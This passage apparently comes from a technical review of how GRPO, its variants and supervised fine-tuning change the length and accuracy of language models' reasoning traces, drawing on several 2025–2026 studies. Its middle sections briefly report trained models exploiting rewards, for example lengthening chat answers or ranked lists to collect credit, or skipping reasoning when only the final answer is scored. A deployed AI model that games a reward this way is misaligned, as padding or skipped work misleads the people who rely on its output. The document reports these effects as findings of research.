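| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0% | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7% | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 | 70.6 → 69.4% | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1% | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM | 40.6 → 53.1% | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1% | 1,093 → 701 |

Traces became 36 to 68 percent shorter. The paper's claim that accuracy was preserved or improved is true of the average over the four sets. But every mathematics score fell by one to three points, and the whole gain came from MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice science test. The researchers also chose checkpoints that had short traces and reasonable accuracy.

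The experiment ran only the second phase. In place of the first, it started from existing reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1. In effect, SFT had taught the models to write traces as long as their teacher's, and reinforcement learning then shortened them. This matches the claim about shorter traces, but the SFT formula predicts long traces here only because the teacher's were long.

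### Why accuracy alone does not decide the direction under GRPO

Fatemi and colleagues prove that a negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that ends an answer and a positive one raises it. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, likewise state that high accuracy leads to shorter answers and low accuracy to longer ones. The conditional prediction may still not carry over directly to GRPO.

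In a GRPO group, however, the advantages always sum to zero. With seven of eight answers correct, each correct answer gets +0.38, for a total of +2.65, and the wrong answer gets −2.65. With one of eight correct, the numbers are the same with the signs reversed. If correct and wrong answers are equally long, the push toward shorter answers therefore cancels the push toward longer ones at any accuracy. Liu, Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the length bias does not have a very significant effect in GRPO.

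What matters more is how the lengths of correct and wrong answers differ. *Cliff* (2026), a paper on training models from the first mistake in a trace, works this out for the version without division by length. An answer of T tokens contains T − 1 ordinary tokens and one end marker. Making ordinary tokens more probable tends to prolong answers, and making the end marker more probable shortens them. Counting each token's advantage with the appropriate sign, and using the fact that the advantages sum to zero, gives

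net push = G × σ × (mean length when correct − mean length when wrong)

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Training lengthens traces if the correct answers in a group are longer than the wrong ones, and shortens them if they are shorter. Accuracy affects only the strength of the push, through σ.

The same count for the original formula, where each token has a weight of A/T, gives

net push = 2 × G × σ × (mean of 1/T when wrong − mean of 1/T when correct)

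A very short answer has a large 1/T, so short failures now have the most influence. Suppose a group has two correct answers of 800 tokens, three wrong answers of 200 and three wrong answers of 2,000. The wrong answers average 1,100 tokens, so without the division the push is 8 × 0.433 × (800 − 1,100) = −1,039, toward brevity. With the division it is 2 × 8 × 0.433 × (0.00275 − 0.00125) = +0.010, toward length. The two results are in different units, but the sign changes because the division penalizes the 200-token failures much more heavily per token than the 2,000-token ones.

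The count is rough because it treats every ordinary token as an alternative to stopping, although a model has a real chance of stopping at only a few points. It also ignores truncated answers, which have no end marker. Even so, it explains a result that the rule about accuracy does not. Fatemi and colleagues trained the 1.5B model on three sets of four AIME problems, on which its initial accuracy was 37.5, 25 and 16 percent. Most answers were wrong at first in every set, yet traces became shorter under both PPO and GRPO as accuracy rose. Before training, the model's correct answers on AIME 2024 averaged 7,462 tokens and its wrong ones 14,269, so moving probability from wrong answers to correct ones would shorten the average.

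Fatemi and colleagues ran GRPO on four unsolvable olympiad problems, so the model had only the drift penalty to train on. It soon wrote fewer than 80 tokens per answer, probably because short answers incur a smaller penalty. PPO had made answers longer in the same situation. Groups with no reward signal, in which the answers are all correct or all wrong, are common. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets and found a mix of correct and wrong answers on only 46.9 percent of problems in one and 27.1 percent in the other.

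### Other ways to divide

*DAPO* (2025) replaces GRPO's average within each answer with an average over all the tokens in the group. It reports that GRPO barely penalized gibberish and repetition in very long answers, and attributes unhealthy growth in length to this. GRPO also computes the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability at sampling, and clips tokens one at a time. GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) takes the geometric mean of those ratios over the answer and clips the answer as a whole, but its gradient still contains a division by length. Liu, Yin and colleagues propose LUSPO, which multiplies each answer's GSPO loss by the answer's length to cancel that division.

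The table shows each rule applied to the group of eight above, without the common factor of 1/8 or clipping. Only comparisons within a row matter, because common optimizers largely cancel differences in overall scale.

| Method | Advantage divided by | Per token, 200-token wrong answer | Per token, 2,000-token wrong answer | Push in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The answer's length | −0.0029 | −0.00029 | Longer |
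| GSPO | The answer's length | −0.0029 | −0.00029 | Longer |
| DAPO | The group's mean length (1,025) | −0.00056 | −0.00056 | Shorter |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant (here 3,000) | −0.00008 | −0.00008 | Shorter |
| LUSPO | Nothing | −0.58 | −0.58 | Shorter |

Giving each token equal weight has a side effect that Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) call sign-length coupling in *Balanced Aggregation*. In the example, wrong answers are on average 1,100/800 = 1.375 times as long as correct ones, so total blame is 1.375 times total credit. The effect on accuracy seems modest. Across two models and two training sets, the best average accuracy under per-answer and per-token averaging differed by at most 1.3 points, and neither method was better in every case.

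The evidence on how DAPO affects length conflicts. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that DAPO's token-level loss consistently produced longer answers than GRPO, the opposite of what DAPO's designers intended. The paper suggests that the model extends its output to collect incremental rewards, but the loss contains no reward per token. A likelier explanation is that correct answers in those runs were longer than wrong ones, so weighting every token equally would encourage longer answers. In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), by contrast, which trains a model to list the objects in crowded images, short outputs were more likely to earn a positive advantage early in training, and GRPO's division by length pushed the model to list fewer objects.

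### Two tests from 2026

Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same vision-language model with GRPO and GSPO, changing only the loss. Reasoning traces grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, although both losses divide by length. They attribute the difference to GSPO's clipping, which discards far more tokens and discards wrong answers more often than correct ones. Correct answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones. The conditional prediction applies again because clipping has upset the balance between rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones.

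Cancelling the division should then lengthen traces, and it did. On validation questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Base averaged 2,611 tokens after GSPO and 3,940 after LUSPO, while the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct averaged 6,757 and 11,014. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was also higher with LUSPO, at 14.7 against 11.8 percent for the smaller model and 83.6 against 76.7 percent for the larger. Removing the division lengthened traces in this study but limited their length in the Dr. GRPO experiment. The theory can explain both results, but predicting the direction requires knowing beforehand whether correct or wrong answers dominate the update.

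The training questions affected trace length as much as the loss did. GSPO shortened the vision-language model's traces when the training set contained general visual questions, but lengthened them when the set also included harder mathematics problems.

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tests a different implication, that dividing by length can distort an update only if answers to the same question differ in length. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the lengths of such answers had a standard deviation 1.10 times the mean. GRPO's division by length made training unstable, and wrong answers became much longer than correct ones. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already wrote long traces after SFT, the ratio was 0.45 and training was stable. The effect of dividing by length therefore depends partly on how earlier SFT changed the model.

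An unsuccessful replication in the same study is consistent with this. The researchers tried a published method that samples 16 answers and trains on only the eight shortest, which should encourage brevity, but traces grew longer than under the ordinary DAPO objective. The researchers suspect that discarding long answers also removed the penalty for long wrong ones.

The study's main finding is that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length in most settings. The researchers trained many versions of three models, with length penalties of different strengths. Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7 percent on AIME 2024 at about 6,600 tokens with a penalty, compared with 19.5 percent at over 12,000 tokens with the plain DAPO objective. At longer lengths, the model's most frequent answer was correct more often, but its individual answers varied more. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests, accuracy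 was still rising at the longest lengths for two of the models. An objective without GRPO's length bias can therefore still produce traces longer than is useful, and the useful length depends on the difficulty of the questions.

### Where the theory fails

The clearest evidence that GRPO's division by length cannot be the only cause of growth is that traces also lengthened under Dr. GRPO, which removes it. Results from DeepSeek-R1-Zero support the same conclusion. Liu, Chen and colleagues compared its answers with those of its base model on the same 500 questions, excluding truncated answers. Correct answers grew from 621 to 4,965 characters and wrong ones from 1,039 to 8,206. Both grew about eightfold, whereas the length bias alone would have lengthened the wrong answers and shortened the correct ones. Newly solved hard questions may account for some of the growth in correct answers, but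 hardly all of it.

The condition in *Cliff* offers a possible explanation. GRPO compares answers to the same question, while the averages showing that wrong answers were longer than correct ones in both models mix easy and hard questions. Those averages therefore don't establish that GRPO would shorten answers. On a hard question, the longer attempts may be the ones that succeed, even though hard questions as a whole produce long failures. The reward would then cause the growth in length, and changing the divisor would not remove it.

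Some rewards also let a model earn a higher score simply by writing more. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) used GRPO with such a reward to train Qwen3-8B for chat quality, and answers on one test grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a reward rescaled to account for length, answers stayed close to their original length, at 1,178 tokens. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers under ordinary GRPO instead shrank almost to nothing because the model could earn the reward without writing a reasoning trace.

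Mu and colleagues provide an indirect test of how much the division matters. They trained one copy of a 1.5B model only on its correct answers, which brings GRPO close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and another only on its wrong answers. The theory predicts longer traces from the second copy. The paper doesn't report trace lengths for this comparison, but it reports how much accuracy each copy lost under a cap of 8,192 tokens, which should be more for a model with longer traces. On AIME 2024, the copy trained on wrong answers lost 5.3 points and the one trained on correct answers lost 3.8. After the researchers removed the length bias, the losses were 4.9 and 3.7 points. Most of the gap remained, which suggests that learning from failures lengthens traces for reasons beyond the division.

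Settings outside the objective can reverse the direction of the length change. In preliminary runs for the optimal-length study, Qwen3-1.7B-Base generated answers to 512 questions at a time and was then updated on 32 questions at a time, so later updates used answers from a slightly older version of the model. Traces became shorter and test scores fell. When the researchers set both numbers to 64, traces grew steadily and scores remained stable.

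## Experiments in which supervised training copies another model's reasoning

If a model trained with SFT copies the length of its teacher's traces, GRPO's reasoning will seem short by comparison when those traces are long, and long when they are short. Several experiments allow a rough test of this, because their teachers' traces differ greatly in length.

### One set of physics problems, two methods

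*Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* comes closest to a matched comparison. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write problems in quantum field theory, the physics of particles and the fields they arise from, and kept those that GPT-5 could also solve. That left 1,026 easy problems for training. Each requires a Python function that computes the answer, so a program can check it against test values. Both methods started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already been trained to imitate one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, and wrote long traces with frequent backtracking.

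For GRPO, the model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if its function passed every test and 0 otherwise. For SFT, a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, attempted each problem five times, and the researchers kept the 3,761 correct traces. These traces cover 900 of the 1,026 problems, because the teacher never solved the other 126. GRPO took 640 GPU-hours and SFT took 5. Generating traces from all the teachers the researchers tried took another 144.

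| Test set | Before | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy synthetic problems | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| Medium synthetic problems | 26.7% | 43.2% | 45.4% |
| Hard synthetic problems | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Problems from textbooks and courses | 8.8% | 14.4% | 10.1% |
| Problems from physics papers | 19.1% | 25.0% | 19.5% |
| TPBench, a private set written by physicists | 25.7% | 31.4% | 29.0% |

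SFT did better on the easy and medium problems, which came from the same source as the training set, while GRPO did better on all three human-written sets. SFT on harder synthetic problems improved scores on the human-written sets more than the SFT run in the table did, so the result depends partly on the choice of training problems. The researchers kept the GRPO checkpoint that scored best on the easy test problems but used the last SFT checkpoint, so any resulting bias in the first row favors GRPO.

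The next table sets average length beside backtracking on the easy test problems.

| | Before | After GRPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, all traces | 7,148 | 7,136 | 8,361 |
| Tokens, correct traces | 3,594 | 5,399 | about 5,430 |
| Tokens, wrong traces | 9,406 | about 9,180 | 12,477 |
| Backtracking events, all traces | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Backtracking events, correct traces | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
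| Backtracking events, wrong traces | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |
| Backtracking events per 1,000 tokens | 3.4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The two lengths marked "about" are calculated from the accuracy-mix identity. The paper gives all nine backtracking counts, so they can be used to check the method. Weighting the counts for correct and wrong traces by accuracy gives overall means of 24.1, 23.9 and 14.4, almost exactly the published ones. The calculated lengths also agree with the paper's conclusion that both methods lengthened correct traces and only SFT lengthened wrong ones.

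SFT made correct traces about 51 percent longer than the starting model's, and wrong ones 33 percent longer. But compared with GRPO, SFT's extra length is all in the wrong traces. If these had been as short as the GRPO model's wrong traces, the SFT model's overall mean length would have been about 6,990 tokens, slightly below GRPO's.

The SFT model backtracked about half as often per token as the other two, so its longer traces did not come from more self-correction. The researchers conclude that SFT overrides the model's own habits more than GRPO does. However, they counted backtracking by matching fixed phrases, which they checked by hand on traces from "both models", apparently the starting model and the GRPO model. If Qwen3-30B-A3B uses different phrases to correct itself, and the SFT model learned them, the count would be too low for the SFT model.

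The study also offers some evidence on grounding. The researchers had gpt-oss-120B classify the errors in wrong answers to ten problems on which both methods had brought large gains. Factual errors included misremembered physics, misreadings of the problem and contradictions of earlier results. Wrong answers averaged 0.55 major factual errors before training, 0.28 after GRPO and 0.32 after SFT. The GRPO model gave 240 wrong answers to these problems and the SFT model gave 214, so each made about 67 or 68 major factual errors in total, compared with roughly 400 before training.

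The difference between the two methods is small, and the classification is too uncertain to show which did better. Among the same 52 wrong answers, gpt-oss-120B found 26 factual errors and a second classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 16. The analysis also leaves out correct answers, which can contain factual errors too. Still, it suggests that both methods made the model more accurate about physics, and that GRPO did so without worked solutions to copy.

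### Three teachers for one student

The researchers tried two other teachers on the same easy problems. The three teachers' traces differ widely in average length, calculated as each teacher's total training tokens divided by its number of correct traces.

| Teacher | Correct traces | Tokens per trace | Student's accuracy on easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 3,762 | about 1,970 | 50.4% |
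| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3,761 | about 5,190 | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 4,456 | about 11,740 | 47.3% |

The best teacher of the three was the weakest at solving the problems. The researchers suspect it worked best because its style was closest to the student's. The traces from gpt-oss-120B were much shorter than the student's and had little of the student's reflection and backtracking, while those from Qwen3.5-122B-A10B were longer and perhaps too complex for a 7B model to follow.

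The student fine-tuned on Qwen3-30B-A3B's traces wrote correct traces of about 5,430 tokens, close to the length of its training examples, about 5,190. This is what we would expect if the student had copied its teacher's length. But the GRPO model's correct traces reached 5,399 tokens without any teacher, so the match could be a coincidence. Both models had learned to solve more problems, and the newly solved ones may need longer solutions.

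The wrong answers fit the prediction less well. They averaged 12,477 tokens, 2.4 times the length of the average training example. The paper attributes their length to the teacher's wordiness. Another possibility is that SFT doesn't teach a model when to abandon a failing attempt, because every training example reaches a correct answer. The model may learn to keep working until it finds the answer, and so continue for a very long time when it can't find one. GRPO does train on wrong answers, though it rewards short ones no more than long ones. It is less likely that the SFT model's wrong answers were longer because the problems it failed to solve were harder, since the GRPO model got slightly more problems wrong and its wrong answers were about 3,300 tokens shorter.

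The trace analysis covers only the student of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Measuring the traces of the other two students would be a much better test, because their training examples differed sixfold in length while the problems and the starting model were the same.

### Supervised training before GRPO

Chen and colleagues tested how SFT beforehand affects GRPO in vision-language models. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO alone, with GRPO after SFT on 5,000 examples, and with GRPO after SFT on 10,000. GRPO alone gave the shortest responses and the highest final reward, about 0.5. The 10,000-example model wrote the longest responses and finished at about 0.35, although it started with a higher reward (0.20 against 0.05). The 5,000-example model's responses were intermediate in length.

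Responses may have become longer after more SFT because the model copied its teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which tends to write long traces. GRPO did not remove the extra length, but the main GRPO runs lasted only 49 steps, which left little time for it to do so. Chen and colleagues also ranked the candidate examples by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, and kept the most improbable ones, reasoning that harder examples teach more. This selected the traces that least resembled what such models would write themselves, so a different 10,000 examples from the same teacher might have changed the model's style less.

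The accuracy results are consistent with the reward results. SFT on 5,000 examples before GRPO lowered the average score by 13.5 points, and doubling the number of examples recovered only 0.8 points. SFT alone also lowered average accuracy on six reasoning tests, from 31.8 percent to 21.6 percent with 25,000 examples and to 12.7 percent with 126,413. These models may therefore have been learning to write at length about images without learning to solve the problems, and some of that length may come from failed attempts to solve them.

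### When the examples do not cover the format

A medical study shows a large difference in length that a teacher model's style cannot explain. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical examination questions in three formats: multiple choice, short answer, and a ranked list of possible answers. For SFT, the reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 wrote the traces, with up to 20 retries per question, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. Reinforcement learning used the same questions and rewarded correct answers.

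The two models trained on multiple-choice questions were almost equally accurate on multiple-choice tests (39.6 percent after SFT and 39.3 percent after reinforcement learning). The researchers then asked both for ranked lists, which neither had been trained to produce. The reinforcement-learning model listed 2.3 items on average and the SFT model 141.7. The SFT model's lists began with varied answers and then became repetitive. The researchers suggest that the training examples contained so few lists that the model had become unlikely to produce the token that ends one. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, as the SFT examples did, the SFT model's average fell to 1.5 items.

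These figures describe the final answer, not the reasoning trace, but the same thing could happen in a trace. SFT teaches a model to stop in situations like those in its training examples, and in other situations it may keep generating text. A few endless lists can also dominate such an average.

With training on lists, the order reversed, and reinforcement learning produced longer answers than SFT. SFT on list examples gave lists averaging 2.5 items, close to the starting model's 2.4. Reinforcement learning gave averages of 4.5, 5.9 or 17.0 items, depending on the reward. The 5.9 average came from a reward given in full if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the list. The 17.0 average came from a reward that was larger when the correct answer was higher in the list, but no larger when other answers were left out. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues applied these two rewards to four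 other starting models, the lists averaged more than 700 items. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't guarantee short answers when longer ones are more likely to earn the reward.

In the same study, the model trained by SFT on lists kept writing lists when asked for other formats, and it answered 1.2 percent of short-answer questions correctly. The three models that learned to write lists through reinforcement learning scored between 19.0 and 30.4 percent on the same questions.

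### Teachers that shorten

If SFT inherits the length of its teacher's reasoning, a brief teacher should make SFT traces shorter, which the claim about long SFT traces does not predict. Sun (2026) used a brief teacher in *SignalReasoner*. The student was Qwen2.5-3B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, trained on graduate-level mathematics from wireless engineering. Of the 3,542 SFT examples, 1,546 were wireless problems with solutions by DeepSeek-V3, and the rest came from a general collection of mathematics solutions. Sun gave DeepSeek-V3 the correct answer in advance, asked for concise reasoning that led to it, and limited that reasoning to 512 tokens.

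| Training | Accuracy | Mean output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 907 |
| SFT | 28.8% | 604 |
| GRPO | 34.5% | 668 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 34.4% | 600 |
| GSPO | 34.9% | 279 |
| SFT, then GSPO | 37.8% | 244 |

Here SFT produced shorter answers than GRPO, the reverse of the physics result. The gap is only 64 tokens, and both methods could have shortened answers. GRPO ran under a cap of 768 tokens, less than the starting model's average, so training probably cut off and penalized many long answers. Still, SFT would be expected to produce the shorter answers when the teacher is terse. Replacing GRPO with GSPO, whose clipping can favour short answers, changed the length far more than replacing SFT with GRPO did. Sun warns that the GSPO models may be answering with little reasoning, since the reward depends only on the final result.

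Imitating the training traces doesn't explain the exact length of the SFT model's responses. They average 604 tokens, but the wireless traces it learned from were limited to 512. The general mathematics examples may have been longer, and a small model may also ramble when it fails, as the physics model did. Part of the drop from 907 tokens may have nothing to do with style. A base model has had little practice ending its turn in a chat and may keep writing after it has given an answer, so almost any training on complete answers would shorten its output.

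Sun corrected two software faults that would otherwise have changed the results substantially. First, the starting model's settings specified a different end marker from the one in the SFT examples, so the model failed to recognize the end of its answer and repeated itself. This would have made SFT traces look much longer than the examples. Second, the answer key for multiple-choice questions listed bare letters, but the checker expected each answer inside a LaTeX box. Correct choices therefore earned no credit for correctness, which would have handicapped reinforcement learning. Such faults are easy to mistake for an effect of the training method because each affects one method much more than the other.

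A larger model also gave shorter responses after SFT. In *TÜDÜM* (2026), Bingöl and Türkoğlu set out to make Qwen3.5-27B reason in Turkish, because it tended to switch to English on difficult problems. They trained it on 15,991 Turkish examples, most of them mathematics problems with traces by DeepSeek-V3.2. Average responses fell from 7,163 words to 4,202 on AIME 2024, from 1,266 to 404 on a Turkish general-knowledge test, and from 1,752 to 330 on an instruction-following test. The share of AIME 2024 responses that used up their thinking budget fell from 15.6 to 2.2 percent, which would lower the mean even if typical traces stayed the same length.

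The change of language accounts for some of the drop, because Turkish often uses suffixes where English uses separate words. "In our houses", for example, is the single word "evlerimizde". But that can hardly explain a fivefold reduction, or a large one on easier questions, where the original model was less likely to switch to English. Bingöl and Türkoğlu point instead to the teacher's limited output budget, from which the student probably learned to write shorter traces. That budget was generous for mathematics and science, however, with 28,672 tokens for thinking and 4,096 for the rest of the output. The selection of examples may have mattered more. Bingöl and Türkoğlu removed traces with wrong answers, which are often the longest, so the student trained on shorter traces than the teacher normally produces.

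The shorter responses were less accurate. The average score over six tests fell from 81.7 to 75.8 percent after SFT, and a later stage of GRPO-style training raised it to 78.1. Bingöl and Türkoğlu did not train a model by reinforcement learning alone, so their results cannot show which method would have produced shorter traces. They do show that SFT on a reasoning model's traces does not always lengthen responses.

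### How length changes during SFT

Even with the same teacher, response length depends on when training stops. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs on 20,480 mathematics questions, each with one correct response from Qwen3-32B, and tested the model along the way. Responses became much longer early in training and then gradually shorter, although the examples never changed. The longest responses tended to come with the lowest scores.

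The mix of correct and wrong answers would produce some of this pattern by itself. But the researchers also searched the traces for signs of backtracking, checking and changes of strategy. They found that early checkpoints often returned to unproductive paths, while later ones reached higher accuracy with less exploration. The model may learn to explore long before it learns when to stop, plausibly because a long example contains thousands of tokens of exploration and only one end marker.

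A comparison that stops SFT early may therefore measure it when its responses are longest and its accuracy is lowest. With 640 updates in each case, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 61.7 percent on AIME 2024, while a single pass over 20,000 gave 48.0 percent. This objection applies less to the physics experiment, where SFT made five passes and extending it to ten did not improve accuracy further. Too much training can also lengthen responses. When Ren and colleagues doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and made 16 passes, length began to rise again and accuracy fell, even in mathematics.

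Model size also affects response length. Ren and colleagues trained models of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same examples. The larger models' responses shrank sooner and settled at shorter lengths, while the smaller models' responses stayed long. The researchers suggest that weaker models copy the surface of long reasoning without learning how to use it. The two DeepSeek models that Fatemi and colleagues started from fit this pattern. The smaller one wrote longer traces on all four tests, although it was also wrong more often.

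Developers could shorten SFT traces by editing the examples, but accuracy can fall sharply if the edits remove what the model needs to learn. When the researchers removed the exploratory part of each response, leaving only the final worked solution, the 14B model scored 17.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 66.0 percent with the full traces. Training on human-written solutions to the same questions, which are usually short and sometimes skip steps, gave 14.0 percent, slightly below the 14.7 percent the model scored before training.

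Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same questions. Both runs started from Qwen3-14B-Base and used 640 updates, a batch size of 256 and a response limit of 16,384 tokens. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning benchmarks, which covered mathematics, code, science and general knowledge, but results on other abilities were mixed. In the physics study, SFT scored higher only on problems like those it had trained on. Ren and colleagues used a larger student and over five times as many examples, both of which should help SFT generalize, according to their own findings.

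Important differences remained between the two methods despite the matching. SFT trained on a stronger model's solutions, whereas GRPO had to find its own. GRPO also generated and learned from a different amount of text, and its prompt included an instruction about separating the reasoning from the answer. The researchers do not conclude that SFT is better in general, but they warn that GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward and can suffer "entropy collapse", in which the model's answers lose their variety and it stops exploring.

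### How much of the length comes from the teacher

The length of the teacher's examples predicts the direction of these changes better than their size. Traces got longer in the physics experiment, where the examples were longer than the student's own correct traces, and shorter with Sun's short examples. Which of SFT and GRPO produced longer traces also changed with the teacher, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that SFT makes traces longer. But training time, model size and unfamiliar formats all changed trace length even with the same teacher, and failed traces can be far longer than a typical example.

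When comparing methods, the length of the training examples therefore matters as much as the length of the output. The table lists what each experiment kept the same and what it found. Lengths are in tokens unless marked otherwise.

| Study | Starting model | Teacher | Same for both methods | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Starting model, problem set | 7,148 before, 7,136 after GRPO, 8,361 after SFT |
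| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | DeepSeek-R1, working from captions | GRPO stage, with or without SFT first | Shortest with GRPO alone, longest with the most SFT |
| Taveekitworachai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | Starting model, question set, answer format | After training on lists: 2.5 items with SFT, 4.5 to 17.0 with reinforcement learning |
| Sun | Qwen2.5-3B-Base | DeepSeek-V3, plus existing solutions | Starting model, token cap, some of the questions | 907 before, 668 after GRPO, 604 after SFT |
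| Bingöl and Türkoğlu | Qwen3.5-27B | DeepSeek-V3.2 for mathematics | No model trained by reinforcement learning alone | 7,163 words before and 4,202 after SFT, on AIME 2024 |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | Qwen3-32B | Starting model, questions, batch size, updates, response limit | Rose, then fell, during SFT |

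## Experiments in which supervised training copies the model's own correct answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model on its own correct answers. GRPO also trains on the model's own answers, so neither method copies the wordiness of a separate teacher model. The SFT formula still predicts traces about as long as the examples. If a model averages 400 tokens when it is right and 900 when it is wrong, training it only on the right answers should pull its average toward 400.

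GRPO still differs from rejection-sampling fine-tuning in three ways. It learns from wrong answers as well as correct ones. Its relative scoring gives more weight to correct answers to questions the model usually gets wrong. It also keeps sampling new answers as the model changes, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning often samples only once, before training.

### A preregistered comparison

Chaudhry ran the most tightly controlled experiment of this kind. In each question, the model must filter and transform a range of integers, then give a single number, such as the median of what is left. Both methods started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used three sets of questions: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed questions that the model had solved sometimes but not always. Chaudhry trained each combination of method and question set with three random seeds.

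Chaudhry registered the hypotheses, predictions and success criterion before any training. A difference in accuracy counted only if it exceeded twice the variation between seeds and had the same sign on a second test with wider ranges and more steps. Chaudhry tried 27 SFT configurations to rule out a badly tuned baseline, but ran GRPO with a single, largely published recipe.

On the curated questions, GRPO reached 77.8 percent, while SFT reached 66.9 percent, no better than the starting model. The table's last column, calculated from the paper's training budgets, is the number of tokens each run trained on divided by the number of answers, counting repeats.

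| Training | Test accuracy | Answers that hit the token cap | The same, on larger problems | Tokens per training answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 4.3% | 13.0% | |
| SFT, easy questions | 65.9% | 2.4% | 10.5% | about 430 |
| SFT, mixed questions | 69.6% | 2.0% | 12.2% | about 500 |
| SFT, curated questions | 66.9% | 3.1% | 14.8% | about 500 |
| SFT, curated questions, three rounds | 70.1% | 1.6% | 15.0% | about 530 |
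| GRPO, easy questions | 74.3% | 3.0% | 26.2% | about 650 |
| GRPO, mixed questions | 78.8% | 8.7% | 47.5% | about 1,200 |
| GRPO, curated questions | 77.8% | 7.6% | 34.8% | about 1,070 |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7% | 4.7% | 7.5% | about 480 |
| GRPO, reward for format only | 63.7% | 1.0% | 10.5% | about 560 |

Under the registered plan, both methods were to draw equal numbers of samples on the curated questions, but GRPO drew 19,200 and SFT drew 14,016. The extra samples probably made little difference, because GRPO also led by 8.4 points on the easy questions and 9.2 on the mixed ones, where both methods drew 19,200. Chaudhry added these comparisons after seeing the test results.

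The GRPO models wrote longer traces than the SFT models, so they hit the 4,352-token cap more often, which lowered their scores. Chaudhry bounded this effect by counting every truncated SFT answer as correct and every truncated GRPO answer as wrong. In this worst case for GRPO, SFT rises to 70.0 percent on the curated questions, and GRPO still leads by 7.8 points. GRPO also leads by 6.0 points on the easy questions and 7.2 points on the mixed questions. On the larger problems, truncation was too common to establish a GRPO lead this way.

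Chaudhry then tested the curated models again with a cap of 8,704 tokens, twice the original. GRPO's lead grew to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the larger problems, so the original cap had reduced its measured advantage. GRPO's models still hit the new cap on 11 to 31 percent of the larger problems.

An early mistake in the SFT runs shows how much length can depend on one token. The first recipe did not train the model on the marker that ends an answer, and truncation on the validation questions rose to 36 percent. Chaudhry added the marker to the training and restarted the runs. Otherwise, the experiment would have seemed to show that SFT makes traces longer.

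### Why the traces grew

The original GRPO formula divides each answer's contribution to the loss by the answer's length. Chaudhry's runs used DAPO's token-level loss, which omits this division, so the division can't have caused the growth in length. To explain the growth, we have to look at which answers were rewarded.

Under a token-level loss, traces should lengthen if the correct answers in a group tend to be longer than the wrong ones. That is plausible here, since a model that writes out each number in a range is less likely to make a mistake than one that guesses. The tendency would have to be strong, though, because truncated answers stayed in the loss with zero reward, which favors shorter ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues call this kind of length change reward-driven, as opposed to one caused by the form of the loss.

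The two control runs support this reading. Both used the mixed questions and the same GRPO recipe, but one assigned rewards at random and the other rewarded any answer that finished and stated a result. Their answers averaged about 480 and 560 tokens, respectively, over training, compared with about 1,200 when the reward depended on correctness. All three runs used the same algorithm and loss, so rewarding correctness must have caused most of the difference. Each control had only one seed, but the gap is very large.

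Question difficulty also seems to matter. Training with GRPO on easy questions barely changed the truncation rate on the main test, while training on questions of mixed difficulty doubled it. Hard problems accounted for 85 percent of the second model's gain in accuracy, with its score on them rising from 29.0 to 58.0 percent. The extra length probably helped on those problems. Comparing the lengths of correct and wrong answers within each group would test this directly.

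The controls also give reason to doubt that SFT taught the model anything about counting, because rewarding format alone raised accuracy more than SFT did. When the model sampled its answers instead of always taking the most probable token, accuracy rose from 42.5 percent to between 51.2 and 54.4 percent after SFT, to 60.3 percent with the format-only reward, and to between 70.1 and 77.1 percent after GRPO with the correctness reward.

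### How much fresh samples explain

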